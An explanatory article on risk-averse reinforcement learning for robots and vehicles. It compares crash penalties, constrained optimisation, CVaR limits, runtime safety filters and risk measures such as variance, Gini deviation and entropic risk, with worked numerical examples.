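# Risk-averse reinforcement learning for physical systems: how it is trained and tested, and whether it prevents catastrophic failures

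## Why average return can hide catastrophic failures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to get more reward. Usually the aim is the highest average total reward over many attempts. Risk-averse reinforcement learning accepts a lower average to get less spread in the results, or better results in the worst attempts. Engineers use it mainly for machines that can break or injure someone, such as cars, walking robots, robot arms and drones, because an agent with a high average reward can still crash occasionally.

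### How a legged robot learns to walk

ANYmal is a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it to cross slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles while following commands for speed and heading. Fifty times a second, a neural network takes in the velocity of the robot's body, the direction of gravity, the position and speed of every joint, its own previous output and 108 measurements of nearby ground height. It then outputs a target position for each joint. This network is the policy, the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation.

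The designers use the reward to specify the behavior they want. For ANYmal, it is a weighted sum of nine terms. The main terms reward matching the commanded velocity. Others penalize high joint torques, jerky movement and knocks to the knees or shanks, and one rewards longer steps because they look better. An episode, or attempt, lasts up to 20 simulated seconds and ends early if the robot's body touches something, which counts as a crash. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often discounted so that a reward counts for slightly less with each step of delay.

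The policy is called the actor, and a second network, the critic, predicts how much return is still to come from a given state. After each batch of experience, the training algorithm compares the results with the critic's predictions. It makes actions more likely if they led to more return than predicted, and less likely if they led to less. An ordinary critic outputs only the average return from a state, so two states with the same average get the same value even if their worst outcomes are very different.

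All this takes an enormous number of attempts, so researchers commonly train the policy in simulation and then transfer it to the robot, as Ha, Lee and colleagues note in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024). Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues had already done this with ANYmal in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), because training on a real machine that has to keep its balance is complicated and expensive. Rudin and colleagues simulated thousands of robots in parallel on one graphics processor, which let them train a policy for flat ground in under four minutes and one for rough terrain in twenty.

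Simulated dynamics differ from real ones, and *Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion* (2022) warns that a policy trained only in simulation can be unstable on the real robot. To narrow the gap, Rudin and colleagues varied the ground friction, added noise to the sensor readings and pushed the simulated robots every ten seconds. Unlike a simulated fall, which only requires a reset, a real fall can damage the hardware or cause the mission to fail. In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) give this as their reason for making ANYmal's controller account for risk.

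### What the average leaves out

A driving example from *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) is small enough to check by hand. A simulated car on a grid must reach a goal worth 300 points. Each step costs 1 point and a crash costs 40. A shortcut of 91 steps leads through twelve hazardous cells, each with a 1.2% chance of a crash, so about 13.5% of trips end in one. The shortest safe detour takes 136 steps and returns 300 − 136 = 164 points. The shortcut returns 209 when it succeeds, and even with the crashes it averages 169.4. An agent that maximises average return will take the shortcut and crash on roughly one trip in seven, and by the objective its designers set, this is the right choice. (A crash cost of a little over 80 points would reverse the ranking, so the result depends on how the designers priced a crash.)

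The rarer a failure is, the less it lowers the average return. Suppose a fall reduces an episode's return by 100 points and happens once in 10,000 episodes. Falls then lower the average return by 0.01 points, while a slightly faster gait that adds 0.1 points per episode has ten times as large an effect on the average.

Heger's *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (1994) made the same point with two policies, and the standard survey of the field, García and Fernández's *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), repeats the example. Leaving aside a small term common to both, one policy averages 311 points with a worst outcome of 44, and the other averages 310 with a worst outcome of 310. Maximising the average selects the first policy because its average is one point higher.

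### Chance and ignorance

In the grid example the crash probability was known exactly, but on a real robot it rarely is, so researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) uses the standard definitions. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world that more data would not remove, such as whether a stone rolls under ANYmal's foot on a given run. Epistemic uncertainty is the agent's lack of knowledge, which more data would reduce. For example, the agent may not know how slippery a floor is if no simulated floor was like it.

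Most risk-averse training addresses randomness in outcomes rather than missing information. Schneider and colleagues train a critic to predict the whole distribution of returns, but it learns only the distribution of outcomes inside the simulator. If the simulator omits wet metal stairs, being cautious about that distribution doesn't account for them. In *Risk-Aware Model-Based Control*, Yu and Rosendo (2021) argue that this is the wrong priority for engineering, because engineered systems are nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty about them comes from missing information.

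Some recent work handles the two kinds separately. *SEVI* (2026) presents a method for training robot arms on real hardware. Before each action, the method checks both the predicted risk of a future safety violation and how reliable that prediction is, and hands control to a recovery policy when needed. The second check matters because, in the grid experiment in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, a risk-averse car that relied on its best estimate of the crash probability still drove into the hazard when it had few observations of that hazard.

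### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophic outcome here means a rare event that causes severe or irreversible harm. Which events qualify depends on the machine, and researchers often substitute a milder event that is easy to simulate.

For cars, a catastrophic failure is a collision. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021) adds that when vehicles cannot avoid colliding, they should at least limit the accelerations that people undergo. For legged robots, it is a fall that breaks something, which the simulator represents as contact between the robot's body and its surroundings. For aircraft, it is a crash, and García and Fernández observe that a robot helicopter learning to fly cannot recover from one on its own.

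With robot arms, it is less clear that a failure is catastrophic. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026) study a wheeled robot with an arm and say that maximising average return is unsafe in places that people share with the robot. In their navigation task, failure is a collision with an obstacle. In their picking task, an episode also fails if the robot drops a cube or pushes it too far away, which in most homes would be a nuisance rather than a catastrophe.

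How often a failure occurs matters as much as how severe it is. *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* (2026), a robot-navigation study, models the catastrophe as the destruction of the vehicle, with probabilities of 5% and 10%. No operator of a car or a delivery robot would accept these rates, or the 13.5% in the grid example. High rates are convenient for research because the failure occurs many times in training, but success at avoiding such a common failure is weaker evidence about one that occurs once in a million runs.

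### From exponential utility to deep networks

Concern about relying on averages long predates reinforcement learning. Wang and Chapman trace the notion of utility, which allows two people to value the same outcome differently, to a 1738 paper by Daniel Bernoulli. Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972) applied utility to sequences of decisions with uncertain outcomes. Instead of the average reward, they maximised its certain equivalent, the sure amount that a decision maker would accept in place of the gamble. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) explains that their exponential utility reflects the variance and every higher moment of the payoff, not only the mean. For decades, however, most work with this criterion assumed that all transition probabilities were known, and a learning robot does not know them.

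In the 1990s, Heger noted that most reinforcement learning researchers had not yet considered risk, and proposed an algorithm that judges each action by its worst possible outcome. This criterion rules out risking a rare disaster, but it tends towards paralysis because almost any action has some terrible, extremely improbable outcome. Heger also proposed a milder criterion that ignores outcomes less probable than a chosen threshold. This avoids the excessive pessimism, but it ignores any catastrophe rarer than the threshold.

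In 2002 Mihatsch and Neuneier found a compromise, which García and Fernández describe in their 2015 survey. At each step, a learning agent compares its earlier prediction with the reward it has just received plus its new prediction. Mihatsch and Neuneier's method gives shortfalls more weight than surpluses, and a single parameter sets how much more. By 2015 there were enough such proposals to need classifying, and García and Fernández divided them into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores. The problems were still tiny, and a method aimed at the worst part of the distribution of returns had proved effective only on one with 14 states.

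Deep distributional methods removed that limit. C51, the first of them, and its successor IQN train a neural network to predict the distribution of returns, so a designer can optimize the policy for whichever part of the distribution matters. In 2023, *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* and the ANYmal work of Schneider and colleagues applied this approach to legged robots. Groom and colleagues later extended it to a robot that drives and grasps using a depth camera. In February 2026, Granados and Pacheco's *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* returned to Howard and Matheson's exponential criterion and made it trainable with deep networks.

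### The argument for risk aversion

Granados and Pacheco also state the case for the whole enterprise in its current form. Interaction with real-world applications, they write, "can lead to catastrophic events", and risk-sensitive methods respond with "a penalty for the variability of the return". Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. Training maximises an average.
2. Rare failures barely move an average.
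3. A physical failure cannot be undone, and one machine does not have many lives over which to average it out.
4. So the training objective should penalise variable returns.

Step 1 describes the standard objective. Step 2 follows by arithmetic as long as the penalty for a failure is moderate, though designers can raise it. The argument depends most on step 3, which is where physical systems differ from advertising or video games. Rigter regards average performance as a natural goal when a policy runs many times and the fluctuations between runs cancel out, but a passenger takes part in only one run at a time. Rigter adds that neither passengers nor regulators will be reassured to hear that a self-driving car typically avoids crashes.

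The argument is weakest between steps 3 and 4, where it shifts from severe losses to the spread of returns. Severe losses produce spread, but so do lucky runs, changeable weather and noise in the reward. Granados and Pacheco explicitly count randomness in the reward signal as a source of the variability they penalise, whether or not anything physical has happened.

### Three claims that are easily run together

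Because of that gap, the argument can seem to establish more than it does. There are three separate claims here: that less variable returns are desirable, that less variability means fewer catastrophes, and that a policy trained this way is safe to deploy.

Whether steady returns are desirable is partly a matter of taste. A warehouse may prefer a robot that takes the same time on every trip to one that is slightly faster on average but sometimes very late. Wang and Chapman point out that "risk-averse" colloquially means little more than a preference for less uncertainty, and they narrow the term to mean a desire to reduce harm. Some experiments test the colloquial sense by adding random, zero-mean noise to the reward in one region of a simulated task. A policy that learns to stay out of that region has learned to avoid variable rewards, but nothing there breaks, so the experiment doesn't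 measure whether the policy prevents catastrophic failures.

Reducing the variability of returns prevents catastrophes only if catastrophes cause that variability. They do in the grid example, where the detour returns 164 every time and the shortcut sometimes ends in a crash, so an agent that penalizes variability heavily enough takes the detour. But Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, describe a grid world where this fails. They define risk as the probability of entering an error state, such as a position inside an obstacle, and in their grid world a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for the goal as fast as possible. Similarly, an ANYmal that fell over at the first step of every episode would get almost the same return each time.

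Geibel and Wysotzki also describe a chemical plant whose return is its yield. An explosion that kills people may not appear in that return, and they doubt that it should. Measures based only on the worst returns avoid the objection about steady failure, because a policy that always falls scores badly on them, but they too can reflect only the harm that the reward includes. Evidence that risk-averse training prevents catastrophic failures therefore has to include direct counts of falls, collisions or other failures, as well as the spread of returns.

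Lower variance in simulation, or even fewer simulated falls, is not enough to show that a policy is safe to deploy. A policy could halve the number of falls in simulation and still fall too often for use around people. It could also meet a hazard that was missing from the simulator, and the outcome would then depend on epistemic uncertainty that training did not address. García and Fernández warn that errors in a learned model can be fatal in physical systems, where some states are catastrophic and must be avoided even during learning. Establishing that a policy is safe also requires trials on hardware and a way to estimate the frequency of failures too rare to have appeared in training.

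## Choosing between a price on failure, a limit and a risk penalty

An engineer who wants ANYmal to fall less often has to express that goal in numbers before training starts. The engineer can give falls a large negative reward and still maximise the average return, limit how much failure a policy may produce, penalise risk in the return, or leave the objective unchanged and correct dangerous actions while the robot runs. The choice determines what the engineer needs to know in advance and which failures can still happen.

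### Pricing the failure

People who favour pricing hold that risk aversion is unnecessary if the reward is right. According to expected-utility theory, anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the average of some utility function. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that the return serves as utility in reinforcement learning. If a crash is a thousand times worse than a late arrival, the designer should penalise it a thousand times as heavily, and an agent that maximises the average will trade the two off correctly. On this view, the car that took the hazardous shortcut did so because the crash price was wrong, not because it had the wrong kind of objective. Adding a penalty for spread in returns to a correct price would count the same harm twice.

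The theory also gives a way to find the price. Compare a trip that crashes, a car that stays parked and a trip that succeeds. At some probability of success p, a person would be indifferent between staying parked and setting off:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the return. Suppose staying parked has a return of 0, a successful 10 km trip has a return of 1, and the public will accept one crash per 500,000 km. Knox and colleagues assume a crash happens halfway, so a failed trip covers 5 km. At the tolerated rate, the car completes 49,999.5 successful trips per crash, and the equation gives G(crash) = −49,999.5. The penalty for a crash therefore has to be about 50,000 times the reward for a successful trip.

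The same formula works for the grid car, with the safe detour in place of parking. The car loses 40 points for a crash, which amounts to accepting a crash on up to about 15% of shortcut trips. If the designers would accept a crash on only one shortcut trip in a thousand, they would have to set the return of a trip that crashes to about −44,800 points.

Published rewards have fallen far short of such figures. Knox and colleagues examined ten papers on reinforcement learning for driving, nine of which gave enough information for the calculation. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a trip that crashed halfway a higher return than a parked car. Even under the strictest of the nine, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as a rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply. The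 others were research prototypes from 2021 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what car companies use now. But all eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car's behaviour looked satisfactory, and that practice is probably still common.

Designers may set a low penalty for crashes deliberately, because a new policy crashes constantly. If each crash cancels the reward from 50,000 trips, the agent may learn to stay parked and never learn to drive. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) warns that any large fixed penalty can have this effect, and its experiments showed that tasks with higher returns need a larger penalty. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a low crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

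The training signal still varies widely from batch to batch. At the tolerated crash rate, about one in five batches of 10,000 trips contains a crash, and that single crash outweighs all the successes in its batch. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on training under constraints, notes more generally that large penalty coefficients can increase the variance of the updates and produce overly cautious policies.

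Someone also has to decide how much a failure counts relative to other outcomes. Knox and colleagues are fairly optimistic about using money as the common unit, because government agencies already put a value on small reductions in the risk of death (the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life). They are less sure that one number can reflect the interests of passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators, or that the value of a trip is the sum of the values of its parts.

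### Limiting the failure

Many engineers would find it easier to set a limit on failures than to put a price on each one. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) argue that it is often more convenient to specify a reward together with constraints than to design a reward that produces all the desired behaviour by itself. Their example is a robot arm learning to assemble a product in a factory, where some motions could damage the plant or hurt people nearby.

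The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process. It has the usual states, actions, transition probabilities and reward, plus a cost for each undesirable event and a budget d. The aim is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R(π) is the average return of policy π and J_C(π) is its average total cost per episode. Most training methods turn this into a single objective, the Lagrangian:

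L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost, and the algorithm now sets it instead of the designer. The algorithm raises λ while the policy's cost exceeds the limit and lowers λ when the cost is below it. In legged robotics, this replaces much manual work. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) describes the older practice, in which engineers tune the penalty weights by hand or by automated search and then keep them fixed throughout training.

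A limit can also express requirements that no fixed price can. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), an agent moves between a middle region and two regions that it has to monitor, and it must spend at least a third of its time in each monitored region. Suppose the designer instead sets a fixed reward for time spent in each region. If either monitored region has a higher reward than the middle, the agent goes to the region with the highest reward and stays there. If both have lower rewards than the middle, the agent spends half its time in the middle, which leaves too little for the other two. If all three rewards are equal, every route earns the same return, including routes that never visit one of the monitored regions.

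This causes trouble for Lagrangian training too, because at any moment λ is a set of fixed constraint weights. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that the agent can meet its limits by switching between policies as λ changes, but that the policy it has reached when training stops can't be relied on to meet them. They solve this by adding λ to the policy's inputs and continuing to update λ during operation.

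For catastrophic failures, the more serious weakness is that the budget applies to the average cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a policy with a budget of 25 that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost of 10 is within budget, but one episode in ten incurs four times the budgeted cost. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) objects that a cumulative cost spreads the danger at one moment over a whole trajectory, whereas a collision takes a single time step.

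Tetteh and Fleming also measured this problem by training simulated robots with five standard methods on three navigation tasks with many hazards. The cost in the worst tenth of episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of those policies also exceeded the budget on average, so the figures reflect ineffective training as much as any flaw in average limits. One task gives clearer evidence of such a flaw. The method of Achiam and colleagues had an average cost of 19 on it, below the budget of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

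### Limiting the worst episodes

The obvious fix is to keep the reward, the cost and the budget but apply the budget to the worst episodes. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) gives this as a standard variant of the constrained process. With CVaR, the average cost over the worst fraction α of episodes, the constraint becomes CVaR_α(cost) ≤ d, where d is the budget. For α = 0.1, the policy with ten bad episodes in a hundred now has a CVaR of 100 and violates the constraint.

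Training can fail to meet the stricter limit. In 38 training runs on the hazard-filled navigation tasks, Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stronger or tail-aware constraints. As they tightened the constraints, return fell towards zero while the cost of the worst tenth stayed far above the budget. Results were much better on four simulated walking and running tasks, where a method with a CVaR penalty kept the tail within budget in every training run on three tasks and in four of five runs on the fourth.

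They argue that a tail limit works when the policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. Such episodes were common on the walking tasks, but on one navigation task only 7% of episodes were safe with a high return, and no weighting of the objective can make up for that. This is plausible, but the limit worked only on walking and running tasks and failed only on navigation tasks, so some other difference between the two groups could be responsible.

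The walking result is weak evidence about catastrophes. Its cost counts time steps above a speed limit, so a robot can comply by slowing down. On the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming checked, a version that penalised average cost also kept the tail within budget, so it is hard to credit CVaR for the success. Violations in these tests may also have no physical consequences. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025), which uses the same benchmark suite, a violation neither ends the episode nor changes how the robot moves.

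Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, put the limit on return instead of on a separate cost, maximising average return subject to CVaR_α(return) ≥ β. They prefer this to maximising CVaR directly because a pure tail objective gives less weight to the best episodes, so the agent learns less from its successes. With a limit, every episode still contributes to the average. The floor β follows the policy's own recent results, since each update sets it to 0.3 times the current α-quantile of return plus 0.7 times the old β. This keeps pressure on the tail as the robot improves, but a floor that moves with the policy could not serve as a regulator's safety requirement.

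CVaR limits also depend on a good estimate of the tail. An early method, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, assumes that costs follow a bell curve. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that this can fail when the distribution has a heavy tail or several peaks. Many harmless episodes and a few crashes would produce such a distribution.

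Even a perfectly estimated CVaR gives very rare events little weight. With α = 0.1, it averages the worst tenth of episodes, so a crash that happens once in 10,000 episodes is averaged with 999 others. If the crash has a loss of 1,000 and the others have a loss of 0, the CVaR is 1.

### Penalising risk as insurance against a wrong simulator

A designer who penalises risk in the return doesn't need a separate cost signal or a budget. The best argument for doing so concerns errors in the model. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved that a policy with the best CVaR is also the policy with the best average against an adversary who tampers with the odds. Written for returns, where low values are bad, the underlying identity is

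CVaR_α(Z) = min E[ξ × Z], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

Z is the return, and ξ is the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome. The factors must average 1 so that the new probabilities still add up to 1. The adversary lowers the expected return the most by applying the maximum factor, 1/α, to the worst fraction α of outcomes and zero to the rest. The expected return is then the average over that worst fraction, which is the CVaR.

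For a robot, the outcomes are whole trajectories, and the adversary changes the probabilities one step at a time. Chow and colleagues show that the factors by which it changes them, multiplied together over the whole trajectory, may not exceed 1/α. With α = 0.1 the limit is 10, so the adversary could double the chance of a slip at three steps (2 × 2 × 2 = 8) but not at four, which would give 16. This is much milder than assuming the worst at every step, which leads to very conservative policies.

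The result guarantees that if no trajectory is more than ten times as likely in reality as in the simulator, the policy's average return in reality will be at least its simulated CVaR at level 0.1. For someone who doesn't fully trust the simulator they train in, this is a better reason for risk aversion than a preference for steady returns. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on this result, basing a method for training policies that tolerate modelling errors on the adversarial form of CVaR.

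But the guarantee has limits, and *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021) claims robustness only to "particular distribution shifts". The adversary multiplies probabilities, so it cannot introduce an event that has zero probability in the simulator. If the simulator has no wet metal stairs, no value of α above zero will prepare the policy for them. The designer has to add the hazard to the simulator, for instance by randomising friction over a range that includes wet metal, before the adversary can make it more frequent.

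Small errors at each step can also compound and exceed the budget. A 20-second episode at 50 actions per second has 1,000 steps. If each transition along some trajectory is 1% more likely in reality than in simulation, the whole trajectory is about 21,000 times as likely, far beyond a cap of ten. A slight but persistent error in motor strength or friction could therefore fall outside the guarantee.

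The guarantee also covers average return, not the number of crashes. If the reward function subtracts little for a crash, a policy can crash more often in the adversary's world and still keep a respectable average. So a designer who chooses a risk penalty still has to decide how much to subtract for a crash, although the risk penalty gives that amount more weight.

### Correcting actions while the robot runs

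A price on failure, a limit and a risk penalty all shape the policy during training. A runtime safety filter checks each action just before the motors carry it out and changes the action if it looks dangerous. Such a filter suits legged robots because they rarely fall without warning. For example, a foot scuffs the ground or a recovery step lands badly, and the robot falls several steps later.

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained such a filter on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. It works as follows:

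1. During simulated runs, the researchers label a moment as safe if no run-ending failure, such as a fall, occurs within the next H control steps, and as unsafe otherwise. An unsafe label counts for less if the failure is further away.
2. Five neural networks learn to predict the probability of staying safe over those H steps. The training data come from separate stores of safe and unsafe moments, with 80% from the unsafe store, so the networks don't forget what a fall looks like once falls become rare.
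3. The filter combines the five predictions with CVaR at level 0.4, which here means averaging the two most pessimistic networks.
4. When the policy proposes an action, the filter estimates how the safety score would change and in which direction, a, an adjustment would raise the score fastest.
5. If the score would stay high enough, the action goes through unchanged. If not, the filter applies the correction below.
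6. During training, the policy pays a small penalty for the distance between its proposed action and the corrected one, so it gradually learns to need less correction.

The correction in step 5 is a single formula, cheap enough to compute at every control step:

corrected action = proposed action + a × shortfall / (‖a‖² + σ²/k)

The shortfall measures how far the proposed action misses the safety condition, σ is the disagreement among the five networks, and k is a constant. CVaR is computed here over the five networks' outputs, rather than over returns as it was above, so it addresses epistemic uncertainty. The σ² term partly counteracts the caution that CVaR adds, because it makes the correction smaller when the networks disagree.

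Ju and colleagues trained on flat ground and tested with corrupted actions, sudden pushes and uneven terrain. Their robot completed more episodes than an ordinary policy trained with randomised physics and, in most cases, more than a policy with a filter that looks only one step ahead. Their filter also warned of failures earlier than SafeFall, a fall predictor for humanoid robots. On flat ground it gave about 30 control steps of warning (0.6 seconds), against 12 for SafeFall, and on uneven ground it gave 25 against 17. It missed fewer failures (8% against 17% on flat ground) but raised more false alarms (7% against 2%), which is a sensible trade for a safeguard. However, in the same comparison both predictors have an accuracy of only about 62% on flat ground, which is hard to reconcile with such low error rates.

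The filter worked best when it looked 25 steps ahead. With one step, it detected problems too late, and with 50, it was so conservative that returns fell and the robot sometimes failed more often.

Unlike most of the evidence so far, these tests count the episodes in which the robot fails, not just how much its rewards vary. However, they were run entirely in simulation, and the filter has a version of the missing-stairs problem because it learns from failures in the simulator. In one experiment that illustrates the danger, an alternative version of the filter used the simulator's standard physics to look one step ahead. On uneven ground with strong pushes, its safety estimate dropped to about 0.5 when the robot was nearly certain to stay up, and the filter intervened unnecessarily. The preferred version avoids this by learning the effect of actions from recorded data. Neither version can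 help if no available action would prevent the fall.

### Which option fits, and how they combine

Engineers can combine these options. The navigation method in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* trains with a CVaR limit, then adds a separate verification step. Lin and colleagues use two controllers. The emergency controller maximises the long-run chance of staying within a set of safe states, assuming that the regular controller makes the worst possible choices. The regular controller minimises average cost on the trajectories that remain safe. The chance of surviving many steps is a product of one-step chances, so the emergency problem takes the same exponential form as Howard and Matheson's 1972 criterion. Here, though, risk aversion applies to survival rather than reward, so random noise in the reward does not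 affect the emergency controller's objective. So far Lin and colleagues have tested the method on a grid world and a simulated car task with a fixed layout.

| Option | Fits when | What slips through | Combines well with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price in the reward | Failures are common enough in training to learn from, and people can agree on an exchange rate | Harms with too low a price, or with none | A crash price that rises during training |
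| Limit on average cost | Total exposure matters, as with wear or time above a speed limit | Rare episodes with a very high cost | A runtime filter for sudden dangers |
| Limit on the CVaR of cost | Bad episodes matter individually, and safe, successful episodes are common | Failures much rarer than α | Verification after training |
| Risk penalty on return | The simulator contains the hazards but may have their odds somewhat wrong | Hazards missing from the simulator or the reward | Widely randomised physics and a realistic crash price |
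| Runtime filter | Failures build up over several steps and a better action exists | Failures unlike those in its training data | Any of the objectives above, with the filter active during training |

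## Choosing a risk measure

CVaR limits and risk penalties both depend on a risk measure, a formula that turns a distribution of returns into one number. The formulas in common use can disagree about which of two policies is the dangerous one. To compare them, take three invented policies for a delivery robot:

- A returns 100 in almost every episode, but once in 1,000 episodes it crashes and returns −1,000.
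- B is slow and always returns 90.
- C returns 60 or 140 at even odds, depending on whether it has to wait for a lift. It never crashes.

A, B and C have average returns of 98.9, 90 and 100, so a risk-neutral agent picks C. That choice is harmless, because C's bad episodes are only late deliveries. If the designer considers one crash in 1,000 too many, a suitable measure should never rank A first.

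### Measures of spread

Variance is the average squared distance of the return Z from its mean:

V(Z) = E[(Z − E[Z])²]

The variance is about 1,209 for A, 0 for B and 1,600 for C, so by this measure A is safer than C. A's crash lies about 1,100 points below its mean, or 1.2 million when squared, but it happens in one episode in 1,000 and so adds only about 1,200 to the variance. C is 40 points away from its mean in every episode, or 1,600 when squared, so its variance is higher.

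Designers usually maximise the average minus a multiple of the variance, E[Z] − λV(Z). With λ = 0, the best policy is C, which is harmless. With λ = 0.004, A scores 94.1, C 93.6 and B 90, so the penalty makes the agent choose A, the policy that crashes. B scores highest only when λ exceeds about 0.0074.

Variance treats good and bad deviations alike. It also ignores the level of the return, so it misses steady failure. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares nine measures of variability. It defines such a measure as one that is zero for a constant return and does not change when every return shifts by the same amount, so all nine ignore level. One of them, semi-variance, counts only returns below the mean. It is about 1,208 for A and 800 for C, which ranks those two correctly. Another, the inter-quantile range, is the gap between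 a high and a low quantile. For A it is zero unless the low quantile falls within the worst thousandth of episodes. A third, CVaR deviation, is the mean minus the CVaR.

Some methods measure risk by the variance of the per-step reward instead of the variance of the return. *An Alternative to Variance* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a fixed route through a maze, where each step earns −1 and reaching the goal earns a set reward. The return never varies, but the per-step variance is 10 when the goal reward is 10 and about 36.4 when it is 20. Raising the goal reward therefore makes the same route appear riskier.

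Luo and colleagues propose replacing variance with the Gini deviation, half the average gap between the returns of two independent episodes:

GD(Z) = ½ E|Z₁ − Z₂|

Because nothing is squared, the measure is less sensitive to the numerical size of the returns. (They also state that variance is at least √3 times the Gini deviation, but this is true of the standard deviation. A return spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 0.083 and a Gini deviation of 0.167.)

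Switching from variance to the Gini deviation makes things worse for rare, severe failures. The Gini deviation is 1.1 for A and 20 for C, so A now looks about 18 times safer than C. The average minus the Gini deviation equals the average result of the worse of two episodes. With A, a pair of episodes includes a crash about twice in 1,000 tries, so the score falls only to 97.8. To put B ahead of A, the designer would have to subtract 8.1 times the Gini deviation. A crash twice as deep counts four times as much in the variance but only twice as much in the Gini deviation.

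### The entropic risk measure

The entropic risk measure of a return Z is

(1/β) log E[exp(β × Z)]

with β negative for risk aversion. The exponential makes very low returns count enormously. For A at β = −0.01, the average inside the logarithm is

0.999 × e⁻¹ + 0.001 × e¹⁰ ≈ 0.37 + 22.03 = 22.39

The crash happens in one in a thousand episodes but accounts for 98% of this average. Taking the logarithm and dividing by −0.01 gives A a score of about −311, far below B's 90 and C's 92.

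Textbooks often describe this measure as a mean-variance trade-off in disguise. Granados and Pacheco give the expansion behind that description:

mean + (β/2) × variance + smaller terms

At β = −0.01, the mean and variance terms alone give A a score of 92.9, ahead of C at 92 and B at 90, but A's true value is about 400 points lower. This approximation holds when β times the typical deviation is small. That product is 0.4 for C, where the approximation is close, but 11 for A's crash. Smith and Chapman (2021), in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria*, point out that outside this range the measure is hard to interpret and its parameter is hard to set.

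The entropic measure depends on the whole return distribution, but a strongly negative β makes it nearly insensitive to ordinary performance. If A returned 200 instead of 100 in its 999 good episodes, its score would rise by about one point. The measure can still favor a policy that crashes if the crashes are rare enough. If A crashed once in a million episodes, it would score 94.2 at the same β and rank first.

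### CVaR and the quantile behind it

Smith and Chapman give CVaR, the average of the worst fraction α of returns, in a form that is easier to compute. Written for returns instead of costs, it is

CVaR_α(Z) = max over s of { s − E[max(s − Z, 0)] / α }

The best s is the return at the edge of the tail, and the second term is the average shortfall below s, divided by α. For A at α = 0.1, s is 100. A crash returns 1,100 below s and happens once in 1,000 episodes, so the average shortfall is 1.1 and CVaR is 100 − 1.1/0.1 = 89. B scores 90, slightly more than A. At α = 0.01, A's score drops to −10, but at α = 0.2 it is 94.5, and a designer who maximises CVaR at that level would choose A over B. C scores 60 at all three levels.

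CVaR ignores everything outside the tail. C and a policy that always returns 60 have the same CVaR at 0.1, although C returns 40 points more on average. CVaR also ignores how losses are spread within the tail. A policy that returns −10 once in 100 episodes scores 89, the same as A, which returns −1,000 once in 1,000. For a robot, −10 may mean a scratch and −1,000 a write-off.

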